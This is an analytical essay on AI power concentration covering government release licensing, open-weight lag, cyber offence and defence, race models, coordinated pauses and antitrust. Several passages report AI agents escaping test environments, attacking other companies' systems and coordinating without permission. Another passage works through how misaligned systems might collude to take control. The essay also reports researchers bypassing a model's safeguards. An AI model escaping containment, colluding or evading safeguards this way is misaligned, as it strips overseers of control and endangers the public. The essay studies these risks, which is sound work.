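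OpenAI then limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and shared their names with officials. However, RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) quotes the company as opposing such a process as "the long-term default". The government approved a broad release on 8 July, twelve days after the limited one began.

Conner (2026) calls the result a de facto licensing system in *The Many Open Questions*, published in Lawfare. Conner had argued earlier, in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* for the Center for American Progress, that developers could hardly treat requests as voluntary after seeing what happened to Anthropic. The government reportedly finished the framework in early August but did not publish it, so outsiders cannot tell which models it covers or what those models must do to pass.

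A government that can block a dangerous model is a useful check because the developer then needs another party's consent, and a government, unlike a university group, can enforce its decision. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* notes that Anthropic had argued for letting governments block unsafe releases. Conner accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

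The same power over model releases weakens private checks if the government can use it to punish a refusal. An official could quietly offer to approve Norvane's next model if Norvane drops its objection to the minister's plan. The James Madison Institute warns that control over release would let a government extract such concessions, because developers need approval before they can earn revenue. The government would not need to threaten every developer, since they could all see which models it delayed.

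A limited release also determines who can use a model first. Conner imagines the government secretly approving one political party but not the other as a trusted partner before an election. This would be a mild form of the exclusive access that Davidson and colleagues fear. Even if a delay protects the public from hackers, it gives the government and its chosen partners a period when few outsiders can examine the model or match its capabilities.

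Published rules would make it easier to tell a safety decision from a punishment. The government would find it harder to use a release decision to settle another dispute if it had to name the dangerous capability, apply the same test to every developer and let the block expire unless officials produced new evidence. Conner also wants mandatory disclosure, court review and a way for Congress to overrule the executive.

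Court review alone would often come too late. Anthropic's two models were available again after 19 days, while its supply-chain case had already lasted seven months when the company asked for a rehearing. A developer that expects to win in court may still give in if it cannot wait for a ruling.

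## If one AI system went wrong, could others contain it?

If a developer loses control of its model, or gives in to a government that wants to misuse it, other developers may have systems capable enough to limit the damage. This hope resembles the idea of a balance of power in international politics, in which no state is strong enough to defeat all the others together.

### The balance-of-power argument

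Suppose ten developers sell agents of roughly equal ability, and Norvane's agent starts spreading from the electricity companies' networks into banks and hospitals. Agents from the other nine developers guard many of those networks and can close stolen accounts, repair weak points and restore altered records. Each bank defends itself out of self-interest, so nobody has to organise the response. Norvane's agent would have to defeat nine others of similar ability to take over the country, and if it can plan that far ahead, it might not try. The minister faces the same obstacle, because the courts, the opposition and other ministries have capable agents too.

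People may be unable to contain an AI system that has gone wrong without using AI themselves. Planned Obsolescence, an online publication about AI, compares this to police officers needing cars to catch criminals in cars. If AI finds software flaws faster than engineers can repair them, the engineers need AI as well. If there were only one AI developer, engineers might have to rely on the system causing the trouble.

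The argument depends on four conditions: the gap between the strongest system and the rest is small, defence can keep up with attack, the defenders get timely warning, and their systems do not fail or act together. A rough model shows how these conditions combine. Let s be the share of all AI capability that the harmful system holds, w the share of the other systems that respond in time, and e the amount of attack that one unit of defence can stop. The others contain the harmful system if

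w × e × (1 − s) > s.

| Situation | Defence | Attack | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of ten equal systems goes wrong (s = 0.1, w = 1, e = 1) | 0.90 | 0.10 | Contained |
| The same, but attack is four times as easy as defence (e = 0.25) | 0.23 | 0.10 | Contained |
| The same as the first row, but only 40% respond in time (w = 0.4) | 0.36 | 0.10 | Contained |
| Easy attack and late warning together | 0.09 | 0.10 | Not contained |
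| Three of the ten act together, and attack is easy | 0.18 | 0.30 | Not contained |
| One system holds 60% of all capability (w = 1, e = 1) | 0.40 | 0.60 | Not contained |

Either easy attack or late warning is survivable here, but not both. The model is crude because it adds capabilities together, and they may not combine that way. Ten average hackers may never find a flaw that one excellent hacker finds in an hour, so a small lead in capability could matter more than the formula implies.

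### How far behind the followers are

The leading developers' models are close in capability. In October 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 shared first place on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 166, the closest Google had come to the frontier since February, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 set a new record of 174.

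Hospitals, universities and small countries cannot train such models. If they want one that no developer can switch off, they need an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and run. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open model's lag as the number of days since a publicly available closed model first matched its score. On 3 December, the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. It was 64 days behind when its weights were released on 4 November, and the lag grows daily until a better open model appears. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

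Open-weight models lag further behind in cybersecurity. Writing for Epoch AI, Barry estimates the lag at six to seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found a somewhat shorter lag in July. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists earlier measurements of general ability.

| Measured by | Date | Ability | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General | About 3 months |
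| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General | 4 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | Cybersecurity | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry | October 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | December 2026 | General | About 3 months |

These figures come from different tests, so they do not show a clear trend. In AISI's own tests, however, the cybersecurity lag shrank from the 6 to 10 months measured for models released between January and September 2025. AISI also warns in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that this result does not predict whether open models will match the large jumps closed models made in April 2026.

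Public tests may overstate how capable open models are. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 tests and found that open models lagged by 4 to 6 months on tests with public questions, but by 8 to 10 months on tests with private ones. One possible reason is that developers can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident.

### Why the real gap is larger

All these measurements start from the day a closed model became public. Raschka notes that developers may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. If Norvane uses each new model internally for four months before releasing it, an open model that matches Norvane's public one three months after release is seven months behind Norvane. As described earlier, developers never release some internal models.

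Computing power widens the gap further, because anyone who downloads a model still needs computers to run it. A university might run 50 copies of an open-weight agent while Norvane runs 50,000 copies of a better one. Countries also differ greatly. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States since 2022, and about 10% to China. With equally good models and equally efficient software, the United States could run about seven times as many copies as China.

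Having more copies matters most when the work is easy to divide, as it is when searching millions of lines of code for flaws. A defender with one network to protect may need far fewer. Hugging Face's own computers were enough to analyse the July attack within hours.

### How a short lead grows or shrinks

How much a three-month lead matters depends on how fast AI improves. On Raschka's figures, the best closed model scored 368 on 3 December and the best open model scored 337. The best closed models had taken 93 days to gain those 31 points. In round numbers, suppose a leader at 370 gains 10 points a month and a follower starts at 340, three months behind. The table shows five ways the next six months could go.

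| What happens | Leader after six months | Follower after six months | Gap in points | Gap in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both gain 10 points a month | 430 | 400 | 30 | 3 months |
| The follower gains 15 a month | 430 | 430 | 0 | None |
| Both speed up to 30 a month at once | 550 | 520 | 30 | 1 month |
| The leader speeds up to 30, and the follower repeats each step three months later | 550 | 460 | 90 | 3 months |
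| The leader speeds up to 30, and the follower stays at 10 | 550 | 400 | 150 | 5 months |

In the fourth case, the follower is still three months behind, but the gap in ability has tripled. Planned Obsolescence warns of this outcome if AI begins to do most AI research. A company a few months ahead at that point could soon have a system that all its rivals' systems together could not contain.

The outcome depends largely on why the leader speeds up. The third case is more likely if the cause is a method that others can copy or buy. The fifth is more likely if the leader keeps its best model for its own research and has most of the computers. Test points also don't directly measure the ability to win a contest, since 90 points might be decisive in hacking but nearly irrelevant in running a factory.

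### Attack and defence in cybersecurity

Cybersecurity offers the best evidence so far on whether defence can keep up with attack. In April 2026, Anthropic gave Mythos, a model that can build complete cyberattacks by itself, first to trusted defenders. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that these defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. In August, the Chinese developer Z.ai released GLM-5.3, an open-weight model with similarly strong cyber skills. Fasano and colleagues, who work for Z.ai's competitor Anthropic, used simple techniques to get past its safeguards 64% to 100% of the time.

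Defenders therefore had about four months' head start. But finding a flaw protects nobody until users install the fix, and a published fix shows attackers where the flaw is. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) tested how quickly an attacker could use this information. GLM-5.3 was given the fixes that Mozilla had published for its Firefox browser but not yet sent to users. The model built a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer without the visitor clicking anything. It succeeded against all six versions released between 17 September and 26 October, for about $1,000 each. The fastest attempt took 12 hours.

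The low price excludes preparation, which brought the total to more than $100,000. A similar effort against Google's Chrome failed, though Ament and colleagues think better prompts or a stronger model might succeed. They told Mozilla about an unpublished flaw that the recent attacks relied on, and Mozilla fixed it in its 27 October release. They do not say whether open-weight models favour attack or defence overall.

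Late October also brought so many disclosures of critical flaws that people called the month "Black October". Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, had argued a few weeks earlier that the world would have been more or less fine if Mythos had leaked in April. Lambert still largely holds that view, but nervously, and doubts that "fine" was the right word. An attacker who has found a browser flaw still has to lure people to a harmful page and profit from the stolen data. Disclosures can also rise because defenders are finding more flaws.

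So far, attackers seem able to move faster than many organisations can update their software, but public infrastructure has not collapsed. A stronger model from another developer does little for a hospital that takes a month to install the fix the model wrote. Faster updates might help defenders as much as another capable developer would.

### Why biology may differ

Protecting people from a new disease takes much longer than fixing software, which a company can do on millions of computers in a day. The first widely authorised Covid-19 vaccines arrived about eleven months after scientists published the virus's genome. Nine friendly AI systems might design a vaccine in an afternoon, but people would still have to test it, manufacture it and give it to billions of patients. Meanwhile, the disease could spread without further effort from the attacker.

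A biological attack requires materials, equipment and practical laboratory skill, and suppliers can refuse to sell to attackers. Refusing sales and detecting outbreaks early therefore probably matter more in biology than having a rival AI system.

Models themselves do little to prevent misuse. GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3, refused none of the dual-use biology tasks, which have both peaceful and harmful uses, in a test by the non-profit SaferAI, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. This shows that the model did not block these requests, but not that its help would be enough to make a weapon.

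### Whether the warning would come in time

The Hugging Face attack was a small test of the whole argument, although no AI system overpowered another. The headline *China’s Zhipu AI model contains hack after OpenAI models go rogue* (Shen, 2026) credits GLM-5.2 with containing the hack, but the model only helped people analyse the evidence.

The warning came late because no other company had known about the agents' earlier misbehaviour inside OpenAI. These agents were trying to do well on a test, but a system seeking power might avoid attention until it had copied itself widely. Other developers' systems would then have much less time to respond.

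### Could misaligned systems cooperate?

Having more AI systems provides less protection if several of them join the same side. Planned Obsolescence describes a scenario in which the AI systems running the American and Chinese militaries are both severely misaligned. Developers are likely to train such systems in broadly similar ways, which could give both an incentive to undermine human control. The two systems might then help each other disempower both governments, even if they had different goals for what came afterwards.

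Two misaligned AI systems with different goals could still gain by cooperating to take control. Suppose each has a 10% chance of taking control alone, and full control is worth 100 to it. Acting alone is then worth 10. If the two together have a 50% chance and would split control equally, cooperating is worth 25 to each. But they would have to recognise each other as misaligned, communicate without being noticed, and trust each other to share control afterwards. A system that expected betrayal might prefer to report the plot, especially if people had credibly promised to reward it for doing so.

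None of the 2026 incidents described earlier involved systems from different developers colluding. The agents that coordinated without permission through their message board all belonged to OpenAI.

Barnett argues in *Distinguishing ways AI can be "concentrated"* that AI systems are unlikely to unite behind one goal if many different users direct them. This argument holds up well if the misalignment is mild. For example, an agent that hides alarms to please electricity companies has no obvious reason to help one that misreports a bank's losses. The argument is weaker if the misalignment is severe, because users don't control a system that ignores their instructions, however many of them there are.

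Larger plots are also harder to hide. If each system independently has a 20% chance of exposing the plan, a plot between two fails 36% of the time, and a plot among ten fails 89% of the time. But similar training may make the systems' decisions far from independent. The plotters also need only enough members to overpower the rest, and in the earlier table, three out of ten were enough when attack was easy.

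### Open-weight models as a counterweight

Open-weight models could put capable AI in the hands of thousands of additional defenders. A hospital can run one without sending patient records to a developer, and no developer can withdraw it. This independence mattered to Hugging Face when commercial models refused to analyse the attack. *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* (2026) describes another case, a policy Anthropic introduced that could silently worsen its model's answers to users who seemed to be training competing systems. Anthropic reversed the policy after criticism, but a defender who relies on a closed model has to trust that nothing similar will happen during an emergency.

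The same essay argues that safety comes from correcting errors, as in medicine and aviation, and that more researchers should therefore be able to work at the frontier. It proposes a shared research organisation with its own large computers and access to the best models, but accepts that it could not match the largest developers' budgets. AISI's researchers already use open weights for some safety work that requires looking inside a model. More openness of this kind would probably help more with detecting a system that has gone wrong than with countering it, because countering it also takes computing power.

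But attackers get the same model, and they can remove its safeguards and run it where nobody can monitor them, often cheaply. AISI estimated that a long simulated attack cost about $46 with GLM-5.2, compared with $85 with the closed models it most resembled. If Norvane finds a dangerous flaw in a closed agent, it can withdraw or retrain the agent, but once it has published the weights, it can only ask people to stop using their copies. This matters for misalignment as well as misuse, because copies with a harmful hidden goal would remain in circulation.

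Developers can reduce a model's dangerous skills before release. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) describes how Moonshot deliberately weakened its model's ability to write working attacks. This also makes the model less useful to defenders, who use many of the same skills to find flaws and check that repairs work. Someone with the weights and enough computing power might also train the lost skill back in.

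Restrictions on closed models may also achieve less once open ones catch up, as Uren (2026) argues in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*. Uren also agrees with a June warning from the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States) that organisations must prepare for faster attacks. The delay before open models catch up is still useful if defenders use it, as they did when they searched for flaws with Mythos. The case for open weights in cybersecurity is therefore fairly strong once defenders have had time to fix the flaws a new model can find. It is much weaker for a model that could help someone make a dangerous virus, because a few months' notice would not give most people immunity.

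## Do fewer developers mean less racing and easier restraint?

More developers may help to contain a system that has gone wrong, but they may also make it more likely that somebody builds one. Developers racing to build the most powerful system can save time by cutting safety work, and having more competitors may tempt each of them to cut more. Slowing down together would also require more developers to agree. These are the two main arguments for having few developers.

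### A model of the race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, model a race between n teams to build the first very powerful AI. It works as follows:

- Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and µ (the Greek letter mu).
- Each team chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
- The team with the highest value of c − s wins, so precautions slow a team down.
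- The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.
- A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e measures hostility. At e = 1, a team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

In the simplest version, no team knows anybody's capability, including its own. Suppose µ = 1 and e = 1, and two teams start with complete safety. If one cuts its safety by one percentage point, its chance of winning rises by one point, which adds 0.01 to its expected payoff. The extra risk matters only if that team wins, which happens half the time, so it subtracts only 0.005. The team therefore makes the cut, and so does its rival. As both keep cutting, winning becomes less valuable because the winner's AI is more likely to fail. They stop at s = 0.5, where the gain and loss from a further cut would be equal, and the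 chance of disaster is 50%.

With six teams, each expects to win only a sixth of the time, so the extra risk costs it less. The teams keep cutting until s is one sixth, and the chance of disaster is 83%. In general, the chance is

1 − µ/(en),

or zero if µ is at least en.

In another version, every team knows all the others' capabilities. The most capable team then keeps as many precautions as it can without giving the runner-up an incentive to overtake it. If the runner-up is close behind, the leader drops nearly all of them. The table uses µ = 1 throughout.

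| Teams | Nobody knows capabilities, e = 1 | Nobody knows capabilities, e = 0.5 | Everybody knows capabilities, e = 1 | Everybody knows capabilities, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 0% | 67% | 42% |
| 3 | 67% | 33% | 75% | 53% |
| 6 | 83% | 67% | 86% | 72% |

Risk rises with the number of teams in every column. But when nobody knows the capabilities, halving the hostility between teams reduces the risk exactly as much as halving their number. Knowledge of capabilities increases the risk. This is a problem for AI because developers publish test scores for each new model, so they know roughly how close their rivals are.

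More teams are generally more dangerous, but they can reduce the risk if each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than cutting corners. With µ = 5 and e = 0.5, the chance of disaster is 3% with two teams and 1.3% with five. Only weak teams cut corners in this case, and a weak team is less likely to win a race with more teams.

The model makes a sole developer look safer than it would be. In the model, the only downside of precautions is lost speed, so a team with no rivals takes them all. A real monopolist might still skip a test to save money, or not know which test it needs. The model also counts only the winner's mistakes, although a developer in second place can cause a disaster too. It leaves out customers, auditors and courts, which can punish carelessness.

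### When competition rewards safety

Customers can change the race if they can recognise a dangerous product. Suppose Norvane can launch its repair agent three months early by skipping a test for missing alarms. If electricity companies run that test themselves and the agent fails, Norvane loses their contracts despite launching early. Cutting corners then helps it less in the race, which has the same effect in the model as a higher µ.

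Nick Reese, a former US homeland security official quoted in ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), suggests judging AI companies as people judge airlines, by whether they are on time and how long they have gone without a crash. Airlines compete hard, but crashes are public and passengers can switch carriers. Missing alarms are much harder to see than crashes. Competition probably encourages safety that customers notice, such as a chatbot that does not insult them, more than it encourages protection against a rare disaster that would mostly hurt other people.

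Vehicle emissions are also hard for buyers to see. *What Volkswagen's Emissions Scandal Can Teach Us about Why Companies Cheat* (Smith, 2017) describes a study in which Kejia Hu and Sunil Chopra used roadside sensors to measure nitrogen oxides from 288,350 vehicles in Europe between 2000 and 2012. They estimated that carmakers were more likely to cheat when they had a smaller market share or when buyers could choose from a larger number of similar models. Carmakers complied more often on expensive cars, whose profits could cover the cost, and on low-powered cars, whose buyers cared less about acceleration.

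Tighter standards had almost twice the effect of both kinds of competition combined. Each 1% tightening raised the estimated probability of misconduct by 1.72%, because compliance became more expensive while weak monitoring left the chance of getting caught unchanged. As in the Volkswagen case, high emissions on the road do not prove cheating, so these estimates depend on the researchers' definition of misconduct. But they agree with evidence from New York's garages, where competition led to more lenient tests. Smith also mentions research that found hospitals exaggerated their patients' illnesses when competition for donor organs was high.

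Competition therefore seems most dangerous when neither customers nor inspectors can see the harm, as is true of much of AI safety today, so better monitoring could make competition less dangerous without reducing the number of developers.

### The calls to slow down in 2026

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced technology, asked AI developers in an open letter to pause training for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed the letter, but no developer paused. In 2026 the developers themselves began to ask for a way to slow down.

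On 4 June, Anthropic said it would expect to slow or pause if other developers at or near the frontier did the same in a way that others could verify. Fortune (2026) quotes its requirement that several well-resourced developers in several countries stop "under the same conditions". Anthropic's main worry was recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and train their own successors. It argued that if it stopped alone, another company would take the lead. The Council on Foreign Relations describes the proposal as an extremely complex form of arms control.

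The AI employees' petition, "Pacing the Frontier", followed on 28 July. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools that a slowdown would need, but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet. State legislators went further in a letter of 4 September (New York State Assembly, 2026), calling on all frontier developers to set up a mutually agreed pacing framework immediately.

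The chief executives joined in on 12 September, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). At 10 a.m. Amodei published an essay arguing that developers must pace their work and warning that rogue agents might take over the internet in as little as six months. Elon Musk of SpaceX agreed an hour later, Altman at 12:30 p.m. and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind at 7 p.m. The heads of four rival developers had endorsed the same general idea within nine hours, but they still had to agree on what "slow" meant.

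Altman said that pacing meant moving more slowly than OpenAI could, not stopping. Amodei wanted common safety standards and limits on the speed of progress, with help from democratic governments. He also proposed agreements with authoritarian ones, starting with a ban on obviously dangerous uses and perhaps ending with a speed limit on self-improving AI. Mark Zuckerberg opposed a coordinated slowdown, according to ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026). David Sacks, a former Trump official, challenged OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. He said that failing to do so would show they were trying to shape regulation in their own favour.

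The statements quickly led four paying users to sue Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business. Their suit, filed on 18 September, alleges that the companies agreed to slow AI and so made the users' subscriptions less valuable. According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), the users do not object to the companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation.

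### What OpenAI did alone

OpenAI had already stopped some work on its own. Axios reported in July that, according to Altman, the Hugging Face attack had forced the company to pause model training. OpenAI also deactivated and encrypted the research model mainly responsible. Fortune reported in September that OpenAI was pausing training a second time after its agents again escaped a test environment. Altman also ruled out selling shares to the public in 2026, saying OpenAI had too much safety work to do.

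These decisions show that a developer can pause even in a fierce race. But OpenAI had a strong private reason to pause, because its agents had attacked its own systems as well as other companies'. A developer has less reason to pause when the danger falls mostly on other people, or when it has not yet had an accident. Anthropic also acted without waiting for rivals when it committed to admit outside evaluators, but this was easier in one respect, because it did not require the company to stop building models.

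### Why a small group can agree more easily

Every developer in a slowdown has to trust the others to keep to it. Two developers have one relationship to monitor, while six have fifteen. If each developer independently has a 90% chance of keeping its promise, the agreement holds 81% of the time with two developers and 53% with six.

A member of a large group also has more to gain by cheating. Suppose a slowdown is worth $100 million a year, shared equally among its members. A member that secretly speeds up takes the full $100 million for one year, after which the agreement collapses and nobody gains anything. With two members, the cheat gains an extra $50 million and then loses $50 million a year, so one year of losses cancels the gain. With six, it gains an extra $83 million or so and then loses about $17 million a year, so the losses take five years to cancel the gain.

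Outsiders can also check a small group of developers more easily. METR already has staff inside Anthropic and access to a training run at OpenAI, so it could in principle report to each company whether the other had slowed down. Tracking dozens of developers with data centres in many countries would be much harder. Developers would still have to agree what triggers a pause, what ends it and who decides.

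But a small group helps only if it includes everyone who could take the lead. Amodei accepts that American companies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China allows. Raschka's comparison with the best Chinese open-weight model puts that lead at about three months, though unreleased models probably make it longer. If two American companies merged, the remaining ones could agree more easily, but the merger would not bring in a Chinese developer. The threat of ending the agreement would not deter a company from breaking it if the company expected a few months of secret progress to give it a permanent advantage.

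### How US law treats an agreement to pause

A joint pause resembles an agreement between rivals to supply less, which competition law exists to prevent. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". US courts judge most agreements under the rule of reason, weighing their benefits to competition against their harms. But they treat a few kinds as illegal *per se*, so companies cannot defend them by giving a good reason. These include agreements to fix prices, divide up customers or restrict output.

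A pause might count as a restriction of output. In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, Felstead (2026) warns that a court might not accept safety as a justification, even under the rule of reason. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an association had banned its members from competing on price, arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Supreme Court called this argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Developers who claimed that competition makes AI too dangerous would be making a similar argument.

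Felstead thinks a court might treat AI more generously, because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall on people who never bought the product. But a company's lawyers would have to consider years of litigation, damages of three times the loss, and state attorneys general who could sue even if the federal government did not.

Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett have proposed a scheme for coordinated pausing. In their scheme, an evaluator tests each frontier model for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer pauses work on it and on similar models, and other developers learn of the failure and do the same. Researchers then investigate the danger, and work resumes once the models meet agreed safety thresholds. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) compares the legal risk of four versions of the scheme.

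| Version | Why other developers would pause | Risk under US competition law |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | Public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Contract between developers | They have promised one another | High; a court might find it illegal *per se* |
| Shared auditor | Each has promised the auditor to stop when told | Lower than a direct contract, but still uncertain |
| Legal requirement | The law orders it | None for doing what the law requires |

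The shared auditor is the most interesting compromise. Suppose Norvane's new agent fails a test, and the auditor then tells five other developers to stop work on similar agents. The six companies have no contract with one another, but Norvane's failure still reduces what the other five can sell. A court might be more sympathetic to this arrangement if the auditor were independent and applied the same objective test to everyone.

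Firm promises, notifications, verification and penalties for cheating would make a pause more reliable by helping developers trust one another, but they would also create legal risk by helping a plaintiff prove that an agreement existed. A voluntary pause avoids this problem because every developer remains free to continue development.

The September lawsuit depends on the same distinction. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reports that the users built their complaint from the companies' public statements. These include Amodei's statement that coordinating on pace would need an antitrust waiver and Altman's statement that OpenAI would not wait for one. Courts have generally refused to treat rivals as conspirators just because they watch and follow one another, so the users would need to show that the companies did more than publicly agree with Amodei.

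An older promise in OpenAI's charter could raise the same problem. OpenAI says it will stop competing with another project and start assisting it if that project shares OpenAI's values, takes safety seriously and comes close to building human-level AI first. This would end the race in the way Armstrong and colleagues recommend, by joining two teams. OpenAI could stop competing on its own, but it could hardly help a rival without that rival's agreement. The charter does not define which projects would qualify.

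### Exemptions and guidance

AI companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption from competition law so they could coordinate a slowdown. The Trump administration dismissed the request as an attempt to keep out competitors, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. FTC chair Andrew Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that wanted both more regulation and an exemption, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) also calls the request a ruse.

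A slowdown could suit the leading companies, since they would save money on training while the rules made it harder for a new company to catch up. Their safety concerns may still be valid, but this self-interest makes their support for a slowdown weak evidence that the public would benefit.

Official guidance would be a smaller step. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) describes how the Justice Department and the FTC withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024, over Ferguson's objection. By June 2026 the two agencies had opened a joint inquiry into new guidance, and several submissions asked them to protect joint safety work. The inquiry had apparently not settled the matter by 17 November, when antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) were still asking for guidance. Most of them opposed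 an exemption, and one warned that industries have long used safety as an excuse for standards that restrict competition.

Developers can already ask the Justice Department for a "business review", in which it says how it would treat a proposed agreement. An existing statute gives joint research ventures the more lenient rule of reason and limits the damages they might have to pay. It could therefore help companies that test each other's models, but it excludes agreements to restrict output, such as an agreement to stop building models. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate over an exemption suggests. Congress could avoid the antitrust problem by requiring every developer to pause when a model crosses a defined threshold, because developers would then be following the law rather than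 an agreement with each other.

### When companies agree to be less safe

Three German carmakers used the advantages of a small group to weaken a safeguard. In July 2021 the European Commission found that BMW, Daimler and Volkswagen had colluded to limit technology for cleaning diesel exhaust. The technology sprays fluid from a tank into the exhaust to neutralise nitrogen oxides. Drivers dislike refilling the tank more than once a year. A larger tank lets the car use more fluid and pollute less, but it costs more and takes up luggage space. The companies' engineers had met regularly since the 1990s, and from 2006 they discussed fitting these tanks and worked to agree limits on their size.

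*Colluding against Environmental Regulation* (Alé-Chilet, Chen and colleagues, 2024) estimated the harm using car sales, tank sizes and road tests from seven European countries between 2007 and 2018. The average tank held 16 litres, 13 fewer than the cars needed to meet the emissions standard on the road. Diesel cars emitted about three times the permitted amount on average, and more than 70% failed the standard.

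The researchers modelled what buyers would pay for and what the equipment cost, then estimated in two ways what the carmakers would have done without colluding. In one scenario, the three companies faced the same incentives as carmakers outside the group, and the whole industry would have met the standard, so the collusion caused the failure. In the other, the industry would have missed the standard anyway, and the collusion made the three companies' tanks even smaller. Even after counting buyers' extra luggage space and the companies' savings, the extra pollution left society between €1.57 billion and €5.57 billion worse off.

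Companies may break a rule together that they would not break alone, for three reasons. An honest rival losing customers to a cheat might report it, but a rival that is also cheating has a reason to keep quiet. A regulator that compares companies is less likely to notice an unusually small tank if several of them have one. If the regulator catches them all, they share the damage to their reputations, and a government may be reluctant to punish a whole industry that employs many of its citizens. Alé-Chilet and colleagues estimate that acting together cut the three companies' expected penalties by at least €69 million to €345 million.

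Norvane could face the same choice. Suppose it would save $8 million by dropping its test for missing alarms. If it does this alone, a rival that still runs the test has a 40% chance of exposing it, and the penalty would be $30 million. The expected penalty is $12 million, more than the saving, so Norvane keeps the test. If the rival drops its test too, the chance of exposure might fall to 15% and the penalty to $20 million. The expected penalty would then be $3 million, less than the saving, so both companies would gain by dropping the test.

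The three carmakers had only about half of the market's sales revenue, but the 21 other carmakers did not prevent the scheme. The three agreed on the size of a tank and how often drivers should refill it. The researchers found no evidence that they had explicitly agreed to break the emissions rules or to use the cheating software that Volkswagen became notorious for. AI developers could similarly agree on an easy test, or on a high threshold for reporting incidents, without discussing whether to be unsafe.

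Competition law was useful in this case because it let the Commission punish an agreement that made cars dirtier. A broad exemption for AI companies could remove an obstacle to a genuine slowdown, but it could also remove this protection against harmful agreements. An exemption only for pauses triggered by an independent test would be safer, provided the companies could not weaken the test.

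## Should frontier AI be built by one project or several?

A government could merge rival AI developers or close all but one, rather than wait for them to slow down together. This would leave one centralised project doing all the frontier training in a country or alliance. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), according to *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025). AGI roughly means AI that can match people at every kind of mental work. Government control also has support on the left. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (October 2026), Ackerman argued that oligarchs should not control a technology this dangerous. The R Street Institute replies in *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026)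 that every major technological revolution prompts similar demands for central control.

### The case for one project

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes a partnership between the US government, its allies and the leading AI companies. The partners would pool their money to build a very large computing cluster, train one frontier model as a pilot, and decide after each generation whether to pay for the next. If the pilot went well, chipmakers would sell their newest chips first to the partnership, and perhaps eventually only to it. Private developers could still legally train frontier models, but would struggle to get the chips.

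Belfield ranks this partnership against private development and a purely national project, with 1 as the best score:

| Property | Private companies | National project | Allied partnership |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Secure against theft | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Safe | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Avoids racing | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Peaceful | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Hard to misuse | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Feasible | 1 | 2 | 3 |

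The rankings are Belfield's judgements, not measurements. Companies do badly on safety because they face market pressure and do not bear all the losses from an accident. A national project could protect its models best, but it would frighten other countries and give one government a lot of power. Including allies would make a secret attack harder to plan, because several governments would have to go along with it.

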